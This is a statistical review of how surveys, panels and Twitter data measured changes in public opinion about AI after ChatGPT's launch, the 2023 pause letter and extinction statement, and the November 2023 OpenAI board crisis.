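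The 0.26-point drop in spring is a standardized effect of about 0.19. It coincided with GPT-4's launch and the pause letter, though nothing in the data links it to either. Some of the drop could come from a change in who answered, even though the survey followed the same people, because only those who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question. About 22% of those who answered in March and April had first heard of it since the previous wave. To account for the whole drop, these newcomers would have had to average about 2.4, more than a point below the people who already knew of ChatGPT. So at least some people probably changed their minds, though not for long. In the United States, by contrast, the rise in concern about AI lasted.

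The Dutch finding of no effect from the tone of the news has limits. With these standard errors, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely. But a person who usually reads a newspaper has not necessarily read its articles about ChatGPT, and such errors in measuring exposure make effects look smaller. Because the model requires a previous answer from each person, it also leaves out the first opinion people formed on hearing of ChatGPT, when the news may have mattered most. Dubèl and colleagues point out that a study that finds no panic cannot show whether news would fuel one. They suggest that a panic may still come if children start using chatbots heavily, since earlier panics about technology often concerned the young.

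### Danish opinions before and after using ChatGPT

The first Dutch questions about ChatGPT came after its launch, but *Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from before then. It used a health survey in central Denmark that had invited equal numbers of people with and without diabetes. In spring 2022 and again in 2024, 5,899 participants said whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. In 2024 they also said whether they had used ChatGPT, and 1,195 (20%) had. Most of these users had only tried it, and 13% said they used it often. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose each answer.

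| Answer | Users, 2022 | Users, 2024 | Non-users, 2022 | Non-users, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 61.5 | 55.7 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| Benefits equal risks | 16.9 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 2.7 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| Don't know | 18.9 | 17.2 | 42.7 | 45.1 |

In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to see net benefits from AI. The gap between the same two groups was also 26 points in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT. This is self-selection, because people who already liked the idea of AI were more likely to try ChatGPT. Users were also younger and better educated, and more of them were men. A pollster with only the 2024 answers might have concluded instead that using ChatGPT makes people optimistic.

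Isaksen and colleagues therefore compared people who had given the same answer in 2022. They focused on the 2,236 people (about 38% of the total) who had been unsure. Of those who went on to use ChatGPT, 29% saw net benefits in 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. After adjustment for age, sex, education and diabetes, users had 3.2 times the odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who had already seen net benefits in 2022, 71% of users kept that view, compared with 52% of non-users. The researchers conclude that contact with AI tools could reduce uncertainty and improve the public's view of AI in healthcare.

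Over the same two years, however, the share of all participants who saw net benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw net risks doubled to nearly 7%. The two findings are compatible because only 226 people were both unsure in 2022 and users by 2024. Of these, 65 moved to "benefits", while 999 people across the whole sample moved away from that answer.

More surprisingly, users as a group did not move towards seeing benefits. The share who saw benefits fell by 5.8 points among both users and non-users, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of use is zero, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. Users who saw benefits were less likely to give up that view than non-users who did, but a far larger share of users held it to begin with. As a result, 18% of all users stopped giving the "benefits" answer and 12% started giving it, compared with 17% and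 11% of non-users.

Users became less unsure relative to non-users over the two years, by about four points. In these raw figures, the extra definite answers were "benefits equal risks" and "risks outweigh benefits". The table therefore supports the conclusion about uncertainty better than the one about improving the public's view.

### What adjustment can repair

The odds ratio of 3.2 and the difference-in-differences estimate of zero are both calculated correctly from the same people's data. Statisticians call this kind of conflict Lord's paradox. It arises because the two methods rely on different assumptions about what would have happened without ChatGPT.

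The odds ratio assumes that users and non-users who gave the same answer in 2022 would otherwise have changed in the same way. That is doubtful, because some people who answer "don't know" would give a definite answer on another day. Most future users already saw benefits in 2022, so unsure people in that group may have been more likely to switch to that answer anyway. Difference-in-differences assumes that the share who see benefits would otherwise have changed by the same number of percentage points in both groups. That may also be wrong, because a group in which 62% see benefits has more people who can stop seeing them. The effect of use on optimism plausibly lies between the two results.

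Statistical adjustment can remove differences that researchers have measured. Adjusting for education mattered in the Danish data because unsure people with more than 15 years of education had eight times the odds of moving to "benefits" of those with less than ten, a much stronger association than the one with ChatGPT use. Weighting can also correct for known differences between a sample and the population, such as age in this sample, which averaged 65. Without weights, unsure users also had 2.35 times the odds of moving to "risks", but with weights the figure was 1.40 and no longer statistically significant. The claim that use moved unsure people mainly in a positive direction thus depends partly on the weighting.

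Neither technique accounts for unmeasured causes. A Danish office worker might have both tried ChatGPT and become more optimistic because their employer introduced AI in 2023. Others may have become more optimistic first and tried ChatGPT afterwards. Isaksen and colleagues asked about use and opinion in the same 2024 questionnaire, so they cannot tell which came first. The Dutch researchers could better establish the order, because they recorded reading habits in the first wave and counted only articles published before each later wave. They still could not rule out that the opinions of people who chose a particular newspaper would have changed differently anyway.

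With enough survey waves, researchers can separate lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, using three interviews with each of 8,806 respondents in six European countries. People whose trust in political institutions was consistently high, especially trust in the EU, had more positive and fewer negative attitudes to AI. This does not show that someone who gains trust will come to like AI. Comparing each person only with themselves removes lasting differences between people, but a new job or a change of interests could still affect both exposure and opinion. Randomly assigning chatbot use, which some survey experiments have tried, removes that problem too.

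The Danish comparison of users and non-users also leaves out most of the effect of the launch. Non-users had lived through the same two years of news, and three-quarters of them had heard of ChatGPT. Any caution that the news caused equally in both groups cancels out. The estimate of zero is therefore for the effect of trying the chatbot, not the effect of ChatGPT's arrival on Danish opinion. The general decline doesn't prove that the arrival changed opinion either, because the questions that came before this one differed between 2022 and 2024, which may have affected the answers, and there was no earlier third wave to show whether the decline had already begun.

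Few other panels surveyed people both before and after the launch. *AI and Worker Well-being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) uses Finnish data from 2018 to 2023, some of it from the same people over time. It found no systematic association between how intensively employees used AI and their job satisfaction, although employees personally involved with AI were more engaged in their work. These outcomes are very different from opinion about AI risk, and the period includes the pandemic as well as ChatGPT's launch.

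Panels that began after ChatGPT's release can track changes in trust but have no earlier baseline, and keeping people in them is hard. In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt surveyed American AI users six times from late 2024 to mid-2025, and the number of respondents fell from 1,007 to 434. If people who lost interest in AI were the first to leave, the remaining group would look increasingly favorable toward AI even if none of them had changed their views.

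### Changed minds and new voices on Twitter

Social media provide a daily record of what people wrote after the launch, which surveys of this period lack. For *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) collected 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users from 30 November 2022 to 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify each tweet's stance towards ChatGPT, and its labels matched a human's on 87% of a test sample. About 31% of tweets were positive, 51% neutral and 18% negative. The researchers also inferred users' occupations and countries from their profiles where they could.

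People whose jobs require programming joined the discussion early, while those whose jobs require a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to post something positive. Some critics joined in response to a post on 10 December 2022, in which a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. Writers, editors and artists responded angrily, and some complained about stolen art and illustrators' already low pay.

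Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more critical mainly because skeptical people joined it, and that the early enthusiasts did not change their minds. They base this on a regression relating each user's average stance, scored from −1 to 1, to the day of that user's first tweet about ChatGPT. Joining a day later was associated with a stance about 0.001 lower, which adds up to a small difference of roughly 0.06 over the nine weeks.

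The regression cannot establish that early users kept their opinions, because it does not compare their early tweets with their later ones. Suppose that each tweet's stance has two parts:

stance of user i on day t = uᵢ + dₜ

where uᵢ is the user's lasting attitude and dₜ is a mood that everyone shares on that day. Someone who joins in late January can post only in late January. If the shared mood worsens from week to week, late joiners will have lower averages than early joiners even when their lasting attitudes are identical. Attitude change alone could thus produce the pattern that the researchers attribute to composition change.

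The timing of when different occupations joined is better evidence, since writers arrived later and were less positive. But the difference of 0.001 a day remained when the researchers held occupational skills and country constant, so the arrival of writers cannot explain it. Changes in who was tweeting probably contributed to the more critical tone, but how much is unknown. Comparing early and late tweets from the same accounts would help settle this. However, users averaged only 2.4 tweets each, so many accounts would offer little to compare, and people who keep posting about ChatGPT for two months are unusual.

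In a study of events, it is harder to control who ends up in the sample on social media than in a survey, because pollsters choose whom to invite, whereas people post about an event when it catches their attention. Someone measuring only the average tone of tweets might have concluded that artists turned against AI on 10 December, but many may have already disliked it and had no earlier reason to write about ChatGPT. Even in a survey, recruiting respondents through social media affects the results. GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling*, an analysis of a German panel from 2023, found that members recruited through Meta's platforms used ChatGPT more often than those recruited from an established social survey.

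Posts are more useful for finding out when an event attracted attention and which groups cared about it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues see Twitter's unrepresentative population as an advantage for studying people with a stake in technology, and they recommend surveys to check whether their results hold more widely. To estimate changes in opinion from posts, a researcher would need to choose a set of accounts before the event and follow them through it. Accounts that went silent would count as missing answers, like dropouts in a panel survey.

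## The pause letter and the extinction-risk statement of 2023

In the spring of 2023, well-known researchers and executives told the public that AI might be dangerous. Their warnings are a more direct test than the release of ChatGPT of whether news about AI risk changes opinion about it, because people who tried ChatGPT or read about it had to work out for themselves whether it was dangerous.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter made the news on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the first wave of signatures in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By 5 May, it had 27,565 signatures.

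On 1 May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists often call the godfather of AI, said on Twitter that he had left Google so that he could talk freely about the technology's dangers. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) linked his departure to the March letter and to growing fears among AI researchers.

The third warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Leaders from Meta did not sign. Unlike the letter, the statement made no specific demand, so it was easier for people who disagreed about policy to sign it and for survey respondents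 to agree with it.

### The first polls after the pause letter

The polling firm YouGov first asked Americans about extinction from AI on 3 April, five days after the letter made the news. Of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). There is no figure from early March for comparison, so we can't tell how much of that 46% the letter caused.

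The survey itself might also have alarmed people. Respondents had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another that quoted the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from journalists and social media users, YouGov ran a revised poll of 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April. It dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end, and asked about AI alongside eight other threats, such as asteroids and nuclear weapons. Respondents could also say that extinction from AI was impossible, and 10% did. In this poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again 46% in total. With 1,000 respondents, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to four or five points, but the original question order had evidently not created the concern.

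Naming a possible cause of extinction seemed to make people more likely to report concern about it. Before the revised poll mentioned any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When asked about nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned that these would bring it about. Those answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear war should also be concerned about extinction. YouGov also concluded that naming a cause raises reported concern, and this effect may account for some of the 46% who were concerned about AI.

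Support for a pause is even harder to interpret. On 3 April, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, after reading that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. In the revised poll, 61% supported it when asked in the same words. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, so the letter's influence may already have been fading. But respondents in the revised poll had first considered nuclear war, pandemics and an alien invasion, which may have made a pause on AI seem less urgent.

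YouGov also randomly assigned two other wordings in that poll. A question that didn't mention the letter drew 57% support, and one that added the critics' reply drew 60%. YouGov inferred that wording made little difference. However, each version went to only about 333 people, so the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

A few days later, a third poll, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, found 51% support. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) used a more neutral question. They mentioned only "some" technology leaders, included the view of others who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Across the three polls, measured support fell by 18 points in eleven days, but much of that fall could come from the changes in the questionnaires.

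### Worry in April and June

Rethink Priorities also provides the closest before-and-after comparison for the extinction statement. Elsey and Moss polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, and Rethink Priorities polled another 2,407 on 2 and 3 June, three days after the statement appeared. The researchers recruited both samples through Prolific and used a statistical model to estimate how each type of person, defined by traits such as age, education and party, would answer. They then weighted these estimates by each type's share of the population.

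Rethink Priorities wanted to avoid an ambiguity in YouGov's question. Someone who says they are "concerned" about extinction may mean that they think it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought of it makes them anxious. Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. The table gives the answers in percent. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published totals.

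| Worry about AI in daily life | 14 April | 2–3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27 | 24 |
| Only a little | 45 | 44 |
| A fair amount | 21 | 24 |
| A lot or more | 7 | 8 |

To summarize the change in one number, the researchers used a measure called the probability of superiority. Imagine drawing one person at random from the June population and one from the April population, and comparing their answers. The measure is

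PS = P(June answer higher) + ½ × P(answers equal)

It equals 50% if the two populations worry equally and 100% if everyone in June worries more than everyone in April. Rethink Priorities estimated it at 52%.

Its report describes this figure as the chance that the June respondent is the more worried of the two, but that is slightly wrong because of ties, according to a footnote in the report. Ties are common because there are only a few possible answers. Based on the table, the June respondent is more worried in about 37% of pairs, the April respondent is more worried in about 32%, and the two give the same answer in the rest. Adding half of the ties to the 37% gives 52% or 53%, depending on rounding.

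The researchers call the two distributions "essentially equal", and the change in the table is small. It is equivalent to eight people in every hundred moving up one step on the scale while everyone else stayed put, a standardized effect of about 0.07. The range of uncertainty around the estimate also includes no change and a very small fall.

"Essentially equal" means that any change was small, which doesn't prove there was none. In simple random samples, each of the three-point changes in the table would have been barely statistically significant. But these samples came from volunteers on a website, and the modeling adds uncertainty, so the result is better described as borderline. The polls were large enough that a rise of more than about five points in any one answer is unlikely.

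This comparison covers Hinton's resignation, the extinction statement and all other news from those seven weeks. It excludes the pause letter, because the April respondents had already had two weeks to hear about it. The June respondents had only three or four days to hear about the statement. Both questionnaires also described a warning, the letter in April and the statement in June. If those descriptions came before the question about worry, they could have raised reported worry in both months and hidden part of any difference between the two.

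The two polls also asked about extinction, but in different ways. In April, respondents chose a verbal answer for the next 10 years and another for the next 50. Only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. In June, respondents gave a percentage for the period up to 2100, and the average was 26%. The different question formats mean that these results don't establish a dramatic increase. Rethink Priorities notes that 66% had answered "not at all likely" in April, while only 13% chose exactly zero in June. But a person who considers something "not at all likely" may well write 1% when asked for a number, and about 1% was the most common answer in June. The average was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Half of the population would have answered 15% or less.

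The small change in worry also helps to date the larger rise in American concern that Pew Research Center found between December 2022 and August 2023. If daily worry and Pew's balance of concern and excitement moved together, much of Pew's 14-point rise probably happened before mid-April or in June and July. The earlier period fits better with the early rise in perceived harm in the AIMS survey. But the warnings may have made people more inclined to call themselves concerned without making them think about AI more often.

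### British views on the causes of extinction

In Britain, opinion seemed to change much more. YouGov has several times shown Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction and asked them to choose up to three as the most likely. It questioned 2,076 adults on 31 May and 1 June 2023, the two days after the statement (Field, 2023, *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans*). YouGov (2023) found that 17% chose robots or artificial intelligence, up from 7% in February 2022. The table shows the percentages who chose each of three causes, and who wanted the government to develop contingency plans for threats from AI.

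| Answer | 2016 | January 2022 | February 2022 | May–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI among the likeliest causes | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Nuclear war | 38 | 43 | 61 | 55 |
| Climate change | 31 | 42 | 41 | 38 |
| Government should plan for threats from AI | 27 | 43 | 44 | 64 |

The rise in the first row is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The earlier trend cannot either, because the share choosing AI had grown by only two points in more than five years. The cause of the rise in support for contingency plans is less clear, because support had already risen by 16 points between 2016 and January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. YouGov described that as the biggest single change in its survey. At that pace, support would have risen by about four more points by June 2023, so the earlier trend doesn't explain most of the later 20-point rise.

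The other threats on the list can serve as a comparison group. Between January 2022 (YouGov, 2022) and June 2023, support for planning rose by five points for meteorites, three for earthquakes and volcanoes, three for pandemics and one for climate change, an average of three points. Support for planning against AI rose by 21 points, so a general enthusiasm for government planning cannot explain 18 points of that rise. Plans for pandemics and climate change already had more than 80% support and little room to gain, but leaving them out lowers the estimate by only one point. Something specific to AI must have happened between the two surveys, though the comparison cannot show whether it was the statement.

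In 2023 Britons were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, with between 9% and 11% calling it likely. This is compatible with the rest of the table because the main question is about the most likely causes of extinction, however unlikely extinction may be. A person can replace asteroids with AI on their list of three without becoming more pessimistic. Some places on people's lists also opened up for AI between February 2022 and June 2023, as nuclear war lost six points and climate change three.

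In the same period, 52% of Britons told YouGov that when they thought about AI, they thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. Only 17% thought first of its apocalyptic potential.

### Seven weeks and fifteen months

The British and American results cover different periods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Rethink Priorities could detect only changes after 14 April. YouGov's British comparison starts in February 2022, so it also includes the LaMDA debate, the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the pause letter. If the British share had risen evenly over the 15 months, only about one of the ten points would have come in the last seven weeks. A change that small would be hard to detect even in polls of 2,400 people.

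The share may also have risen suddenly, since answers to this question can change quickly. YouGov asked it on 21–23 January 2022 and again in February, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. The share who chose nuclear war jumped from 43% to 61%, while the shares for all other causes stayed about the same. The extinction statement could conceivably have had a similarly sudden effect, since the fieldwork took place over the next two days, when the headlines were still fresh. Only a British survey from April or early May could show whether the share was already close to 17% before the statement.

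The two firms also measured different things. Ranking AI among the likeliest causes of extinction takes only a moment's thought about a hypothetical disaster, so a single headline could change the answer. Worrying about AI in daily life is more like a habit. The statement could have made many people think of AI when they saw a list of threats to humanity without making them worry about it more from day to day.

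A third series offers some evidence about timing, although it comes from the United States. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asks people to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It counts "robots" and "computers" as mentions of AI, but not "technology". It reported that 6.9% of respondents mentioned AI in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023.

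This is a growth of 78%. The same report gives it as a "growth of 178 percent", but the second figure is 178% of the first. The two percentages correspond to 24 and 43 people in samples of 350. On that basis, the increase of 5.4 points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 10 points, so some increase is likely but its size is very uncertain. The respondents came from Prolific, and the percentages are unweighted. A reader of the first study, which the Existential Risk Observatory ran in December, warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated. If that bias was constant, it would affect the percentages themselves more than the change between them.

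The organization suggests that news about ChatGPT caused the increase. The pause letter is at least as plausible a cause, because it had been in the news for at most a few weeks and was directly about danger. Either way, the increase came before Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement. By April 2024, after both, the share had reached only 15%, and with 300 respondents in that round, the further rise of about three points is well within sampling error. YouGov's American polling also gives no sign of a lasting rise after the statement, with 43% concerned in November 2023, slightly fewer than that April.

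The share naming AI grew faster later, to 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* counts these people as "aware" of existential risk ("xrisk") from AI. That definition is too narrow, since someone may know all about the warnings and still consider three other threats more likely. The organization calls its method rough and notes that some respondents don't take every question seriously. It trusts the upward trend more than any single percentage.

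### Agreeing with the statement and hearing of it

In a Rethink Priorities survey from June 2023, respondents were shown the text of the extinction statement, and 59% agreed with it while 26% disagreed. When the question was instead whether they supported the statement, 58% did and 22% opposed it. These results provide little evidence of whether opinion changed, because people could react to the text whether or not they had seen the news.

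To measure how much agreement the publication caused, the researchers would have needed to show the same sentence to a similar sample before 30 May. Many people would probably have agreed with it then too. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future, and presented the statement as affirming a growing public sentiment.

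People could also agree with the statement while worrying very little about AI. In the same June poll, 68% worried about AI only a little or not at all. In April, when Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. A person can agree a risk deserves priority, as most would for a pandemic, and rarely think about it. Rethink Priorities adds that people who agree with the statement may not support specific policies that would give AI the same priority as pandemics or nuclear weapons.

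No pollster appears to have asked how many people had heard of the statement. The nearest figure comes from a poll taken before it appeared. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that about three in five American adults had seen, read or heard at least something about artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. The firm questioned 2,203 people between 3 and 6 April, according to its *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023). Some of those who had heard of the term may have known it only from films, and people can recognize it without having heard that researchers fear extinction.

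The missing figure, the share of Americans who had heard of the statement, matters for judging how persuasive it was. The share who worried at least a fair amount rose from 28% in April to 32% in June. Suppose the statement caused the whole rise and affected only people who had heard of it. If three-quarters of Americans had heard of it by 2 June, the share who worried rose by about five points among them. If only a quarter had, it rose by 16 points among them. The polls are therefore consistent with either a small effect on most Americans or a large effect on a minority.

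## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Unlike the pause letter and the extinction statement, the upheaval at OpenAI that autumn gave the public no clear message that AI might be dangerous. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023) reproduces the board's statement, which accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications" but didn't say what he had concealed.

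By the next day, investors were trying to bring Altman back. Early on Monday 20 November, according to the newsletter The Donut (2023), Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI made Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, its interim chief executive. At least 725 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they attacked the board's competence and threatened to quit unless Altman returned, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). By 22 November, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him and had formed a new board. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) discusses that board's weaknesses.

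### What people could learn from it

The public did not know why the board had acted, and how much these events should have changed anyone's view of AI risk depends on that reason. According to The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023), an internal memo of 18 November blamed a "breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance. The Donut repeated a Bloomberg report that Altman's side ventures, including his efforts to raise money for a chip company, had strained his relations with the board. On 23 November, after his return, an Associated Press story published by Fortune, *Why Sam Altman's removal—and reinstatement—as OpenAI CEO actually matters* (2023), still called the dismissal "mostly unexplained".

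Some outlets were less cautious. Time for Kids' *Tech Industry Shake-Up*, written for schoolchildren, attributed the dismissal to a debate about how to build AI safely, then added that the board "may have" acted over AI's risks. Readers could therefore reach different conclusions. Readers who thought the board had discovered a dangerous system had reason to fear AI more. Those who saw only bad management might trust AI companies less without changing their view of the technology, and those who saw a business dispute had no reason to change any opinion about AI.

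Bayes' rule shows how much the missing explanation matters. For a person who is unsure whether advanced AI is dangerous,

new odds = old odds × P(dismissal if AI is dangerous) / P(dismissal if AI is not dangerous)

Boards dismiss chief executives for many reasons, so the ratio on the right is probably close to one. If it is 1.2, a person who put the chance of danger at 10% should now put it at just under 12%. If the board had credibly announced that it had found a dangerous system, the ratio might have been 5, and the same person should have moved to 36%. These ratios are invented, and few people reason this way, but if the public hardly reacted to the dismissal, that may have been a sensible response to weak evidence.

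### How many people knew who Altman was

Most Americans had no opinion of Altman during the crisis, although *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023) described him as possibly OpenAI's most recognizable face. In an Economist/YouGov (2023) poll of 1,500 adult citizens, conducted between 18 and 20 November, 16% viewed him favorably, 17% viewed him unfavorably, and 67% answered "don't know". The share without an opinion was 12% for Elon Musk and 61% for Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister.

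The 67% is only a rough guide to how many people missed the news, because a person can hear that OpenAI dismissed its chief executive and have no opinion of him, and some respondents rate people they have never heard of. YouGov did not report a question about how much people had heard about OpenAI, but the same poll included one about President Biden's recent meeting with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. A third had heard nothing about the meeting, and 16% had heard a lot.

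Altman has since become better known. In April 2026, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of 2,000 adults were unfamiliar with him. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 67%, because Verasight also offered a neutral answer, which 24% chose. About 55% were either unfamiliar with him or neutral, so the change since 2023 may be smaller than it first appears.

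### Concern about extinction on 20 November

On the Monday of the crisis, YouGov asked 1,989 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. It had asked 20,810 adults the same question on 3 April, just after the pause letter. The table also includes results from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of 1,073 adult citizens. All figures are percentages.

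| Answer | 3 April 2023 | 20 November 2023 | 14–18 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Somewhat concerned | 27 | 25 | 24 |
| Not very concerned | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Not at all concerned | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Not sure | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| Very or somewhat concerned | 46 | 43 | 39 |

Between April and November, the share who were very or somewhat concerned fell by three points. In simple random samples, the standard error of that difference would be

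√(0.46 × 0.54/20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,989) = 0.0116

or about 1.2 points. Weighting makes it larger. The margins of error that YouGov published for similar American polls in 2023 and 2024 imply design effects between 1.4 and 1.7. With a value of 1.6, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from almost zero to six points. Rounding makes the result less certain still, because each of the four percentages behind the comparison could be off by up to half a point.

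The share who were not at all concerned changed more, rising from 17% to 23%. That is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The rise does not establish that the boardroom fight made talk of extinction seem silly, because this answer changed the most out of five and nobody predicted the change in advance. The April respondents had also just read a question quoting the pause letter's fears, which may have made some of them reluctant to dismiss the danger entirely.

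### Why the fall is not an effect of the crisis

The November poll was taken three days after the dismissal, but the previous poll was taken more than seven months earlier, in April. If the pause letter had briefly raised concern, April was an unusually high starting point, and concern would have fallen afterwards even if Altman had kept his job. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement followed in May. On 30 October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, and on 1 and 2 November the British government hosted an international summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park. The order and the summit could have alarmed people by showing that governments took extreme risks seriously, or reassured them by showing that governments were acting. The war between Israel and Hamas, which began in October, may also have drawn attention away from AI.

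Later polls suggest that concern was gradually falling anyway. It was 39% in March 2024, and YouGov put it at 36% late that year. According to YouGov (2025), it was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June.

On 20 November, concern was nearly two points above the roughly 41% expected if it had fallen steadily between April 2023 and March 2024. However, the share of respondents who were unsure also changed, from 13% in April to 11% in November and 16% in March, which affects the comparison. Among people who gave a definite answer, 53% were concerned in April, 48% in November and 47% in March, which puts November about one point below a steady decline. Neither difference is statistically significant, so even the direction of any effect is unclear from these polls.

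### What the poll can rule out

To show that an event had little or no effect, researchers need to decide how large a change would matter and check that the confidence interval excludes changes of that size. An estimate of zero is good evidence that little happened if the interval runs from −1 to 1, but not if it runs from −10 to 10.

A very large rise in concern from the board crisis can be ruled out with some confidence. A ten-point rise would mean that only about 33% of Americans were concerned just before the crisis, which is lower than in any YouGov poll from April 2023 to June 2025. A smaller rise is harder to rule out. The 95% confidence interval for November's departure from the steady decline runs from about two points below it to five points above. That comparison also uses the March poll, taken after the crisis, so it could detect only a temporary jump, because a lasting change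 would have affected the March figure as well.

A different YouGov question helps show whether opinion changed lastingly. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 citizens in early June, 35% described AI's overall effects on society as negative. In March 2024, 36% did in response to the same wording, while the share who called the effects positive fell from 29% to 26%. After allowing for weighting, the interval for the change in negative views is roughly −3 to 6 points. A large, lasting turn against AI over those nine months is therefore unlikely, though other events could have hidden a modest effect of the crisis.

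The polls could also have missed a larger change among people who followed the story. If a third of Americans followed it and their concern rose by ten points, the national figure would rise by just over three points, but the April and November polls could reliably detect only changes of about four points or more. The national figure would not change at all if talk of a safety dispute alarmed as many people as the staff's support for Altman reassured.

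Finally, the question concerned human extinction, while the crisis was more obviously about who controls an AI company. People may have lost trust in OpenAI or become keener on regulation without thinking AI was any more likely to kill everyone.

### Trust and regulation

The best evidence on views of regulation comes from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Its *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reports a survey of 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November, a week after Altman's return. Of these, 59% thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% thought it reduced the need.

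The pollster asked people to judge the significance of an event, and those who already wanted regulation could easily see the event as one more argument for it. The result therefore does not show that 59% had become more favorable to regulation. Many voters already wanted regulation two months earlier, when the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 66% would require AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. The institute could have measured a change in opinion on this closely related policy by repeating the question after the crisis.

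Voters also distrusted the industry before the crisis. Tech Newsday's *Public calls for AI regulation in new survey* (2023) describes an August poll by the same institute in which 82% of voters said they would not trust technology leaders to control AI. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, said after the crisis that it had made clear to Americans that they could not rely on private industry to govern AI, but most voters apparently already believed this.

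*Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*, a later survey by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, found that 52% of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI itself. But they were asked after watching demonstrations of a new OpenAI model and learning that the company had disbanded its long-term safety team. The survey did not include a comparison group without this information, so it cannot show how the public normally regarded OpenAI or whether the board crisis had damaged its reputation.

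### The data that would have been needed

There is no known panel study of the crisis, and no known survey of the general public whose fieldwork ran through 17 November. Startup Snapshot (2023) surveyed people between 20 and 23 November, but it began after the dismissal and covered the technology industry, where people were far more likely than the public to have followed the story.

The Economist/YouGov poll surveyed 1,500 citizens between 11 and 14 November, and its next round began on 18 November, the day after the dismissal. If both rounds had included the extinction question, researchers could have compared results about a week apart, both taken after the executive order and the Bletchley summit. With a design effect of 1.6, they could have reliably detected a change of about six percentage points between two samples of this size. With two one-day polls as large as YouGov's in April,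 they could have detected a change of less than two points.

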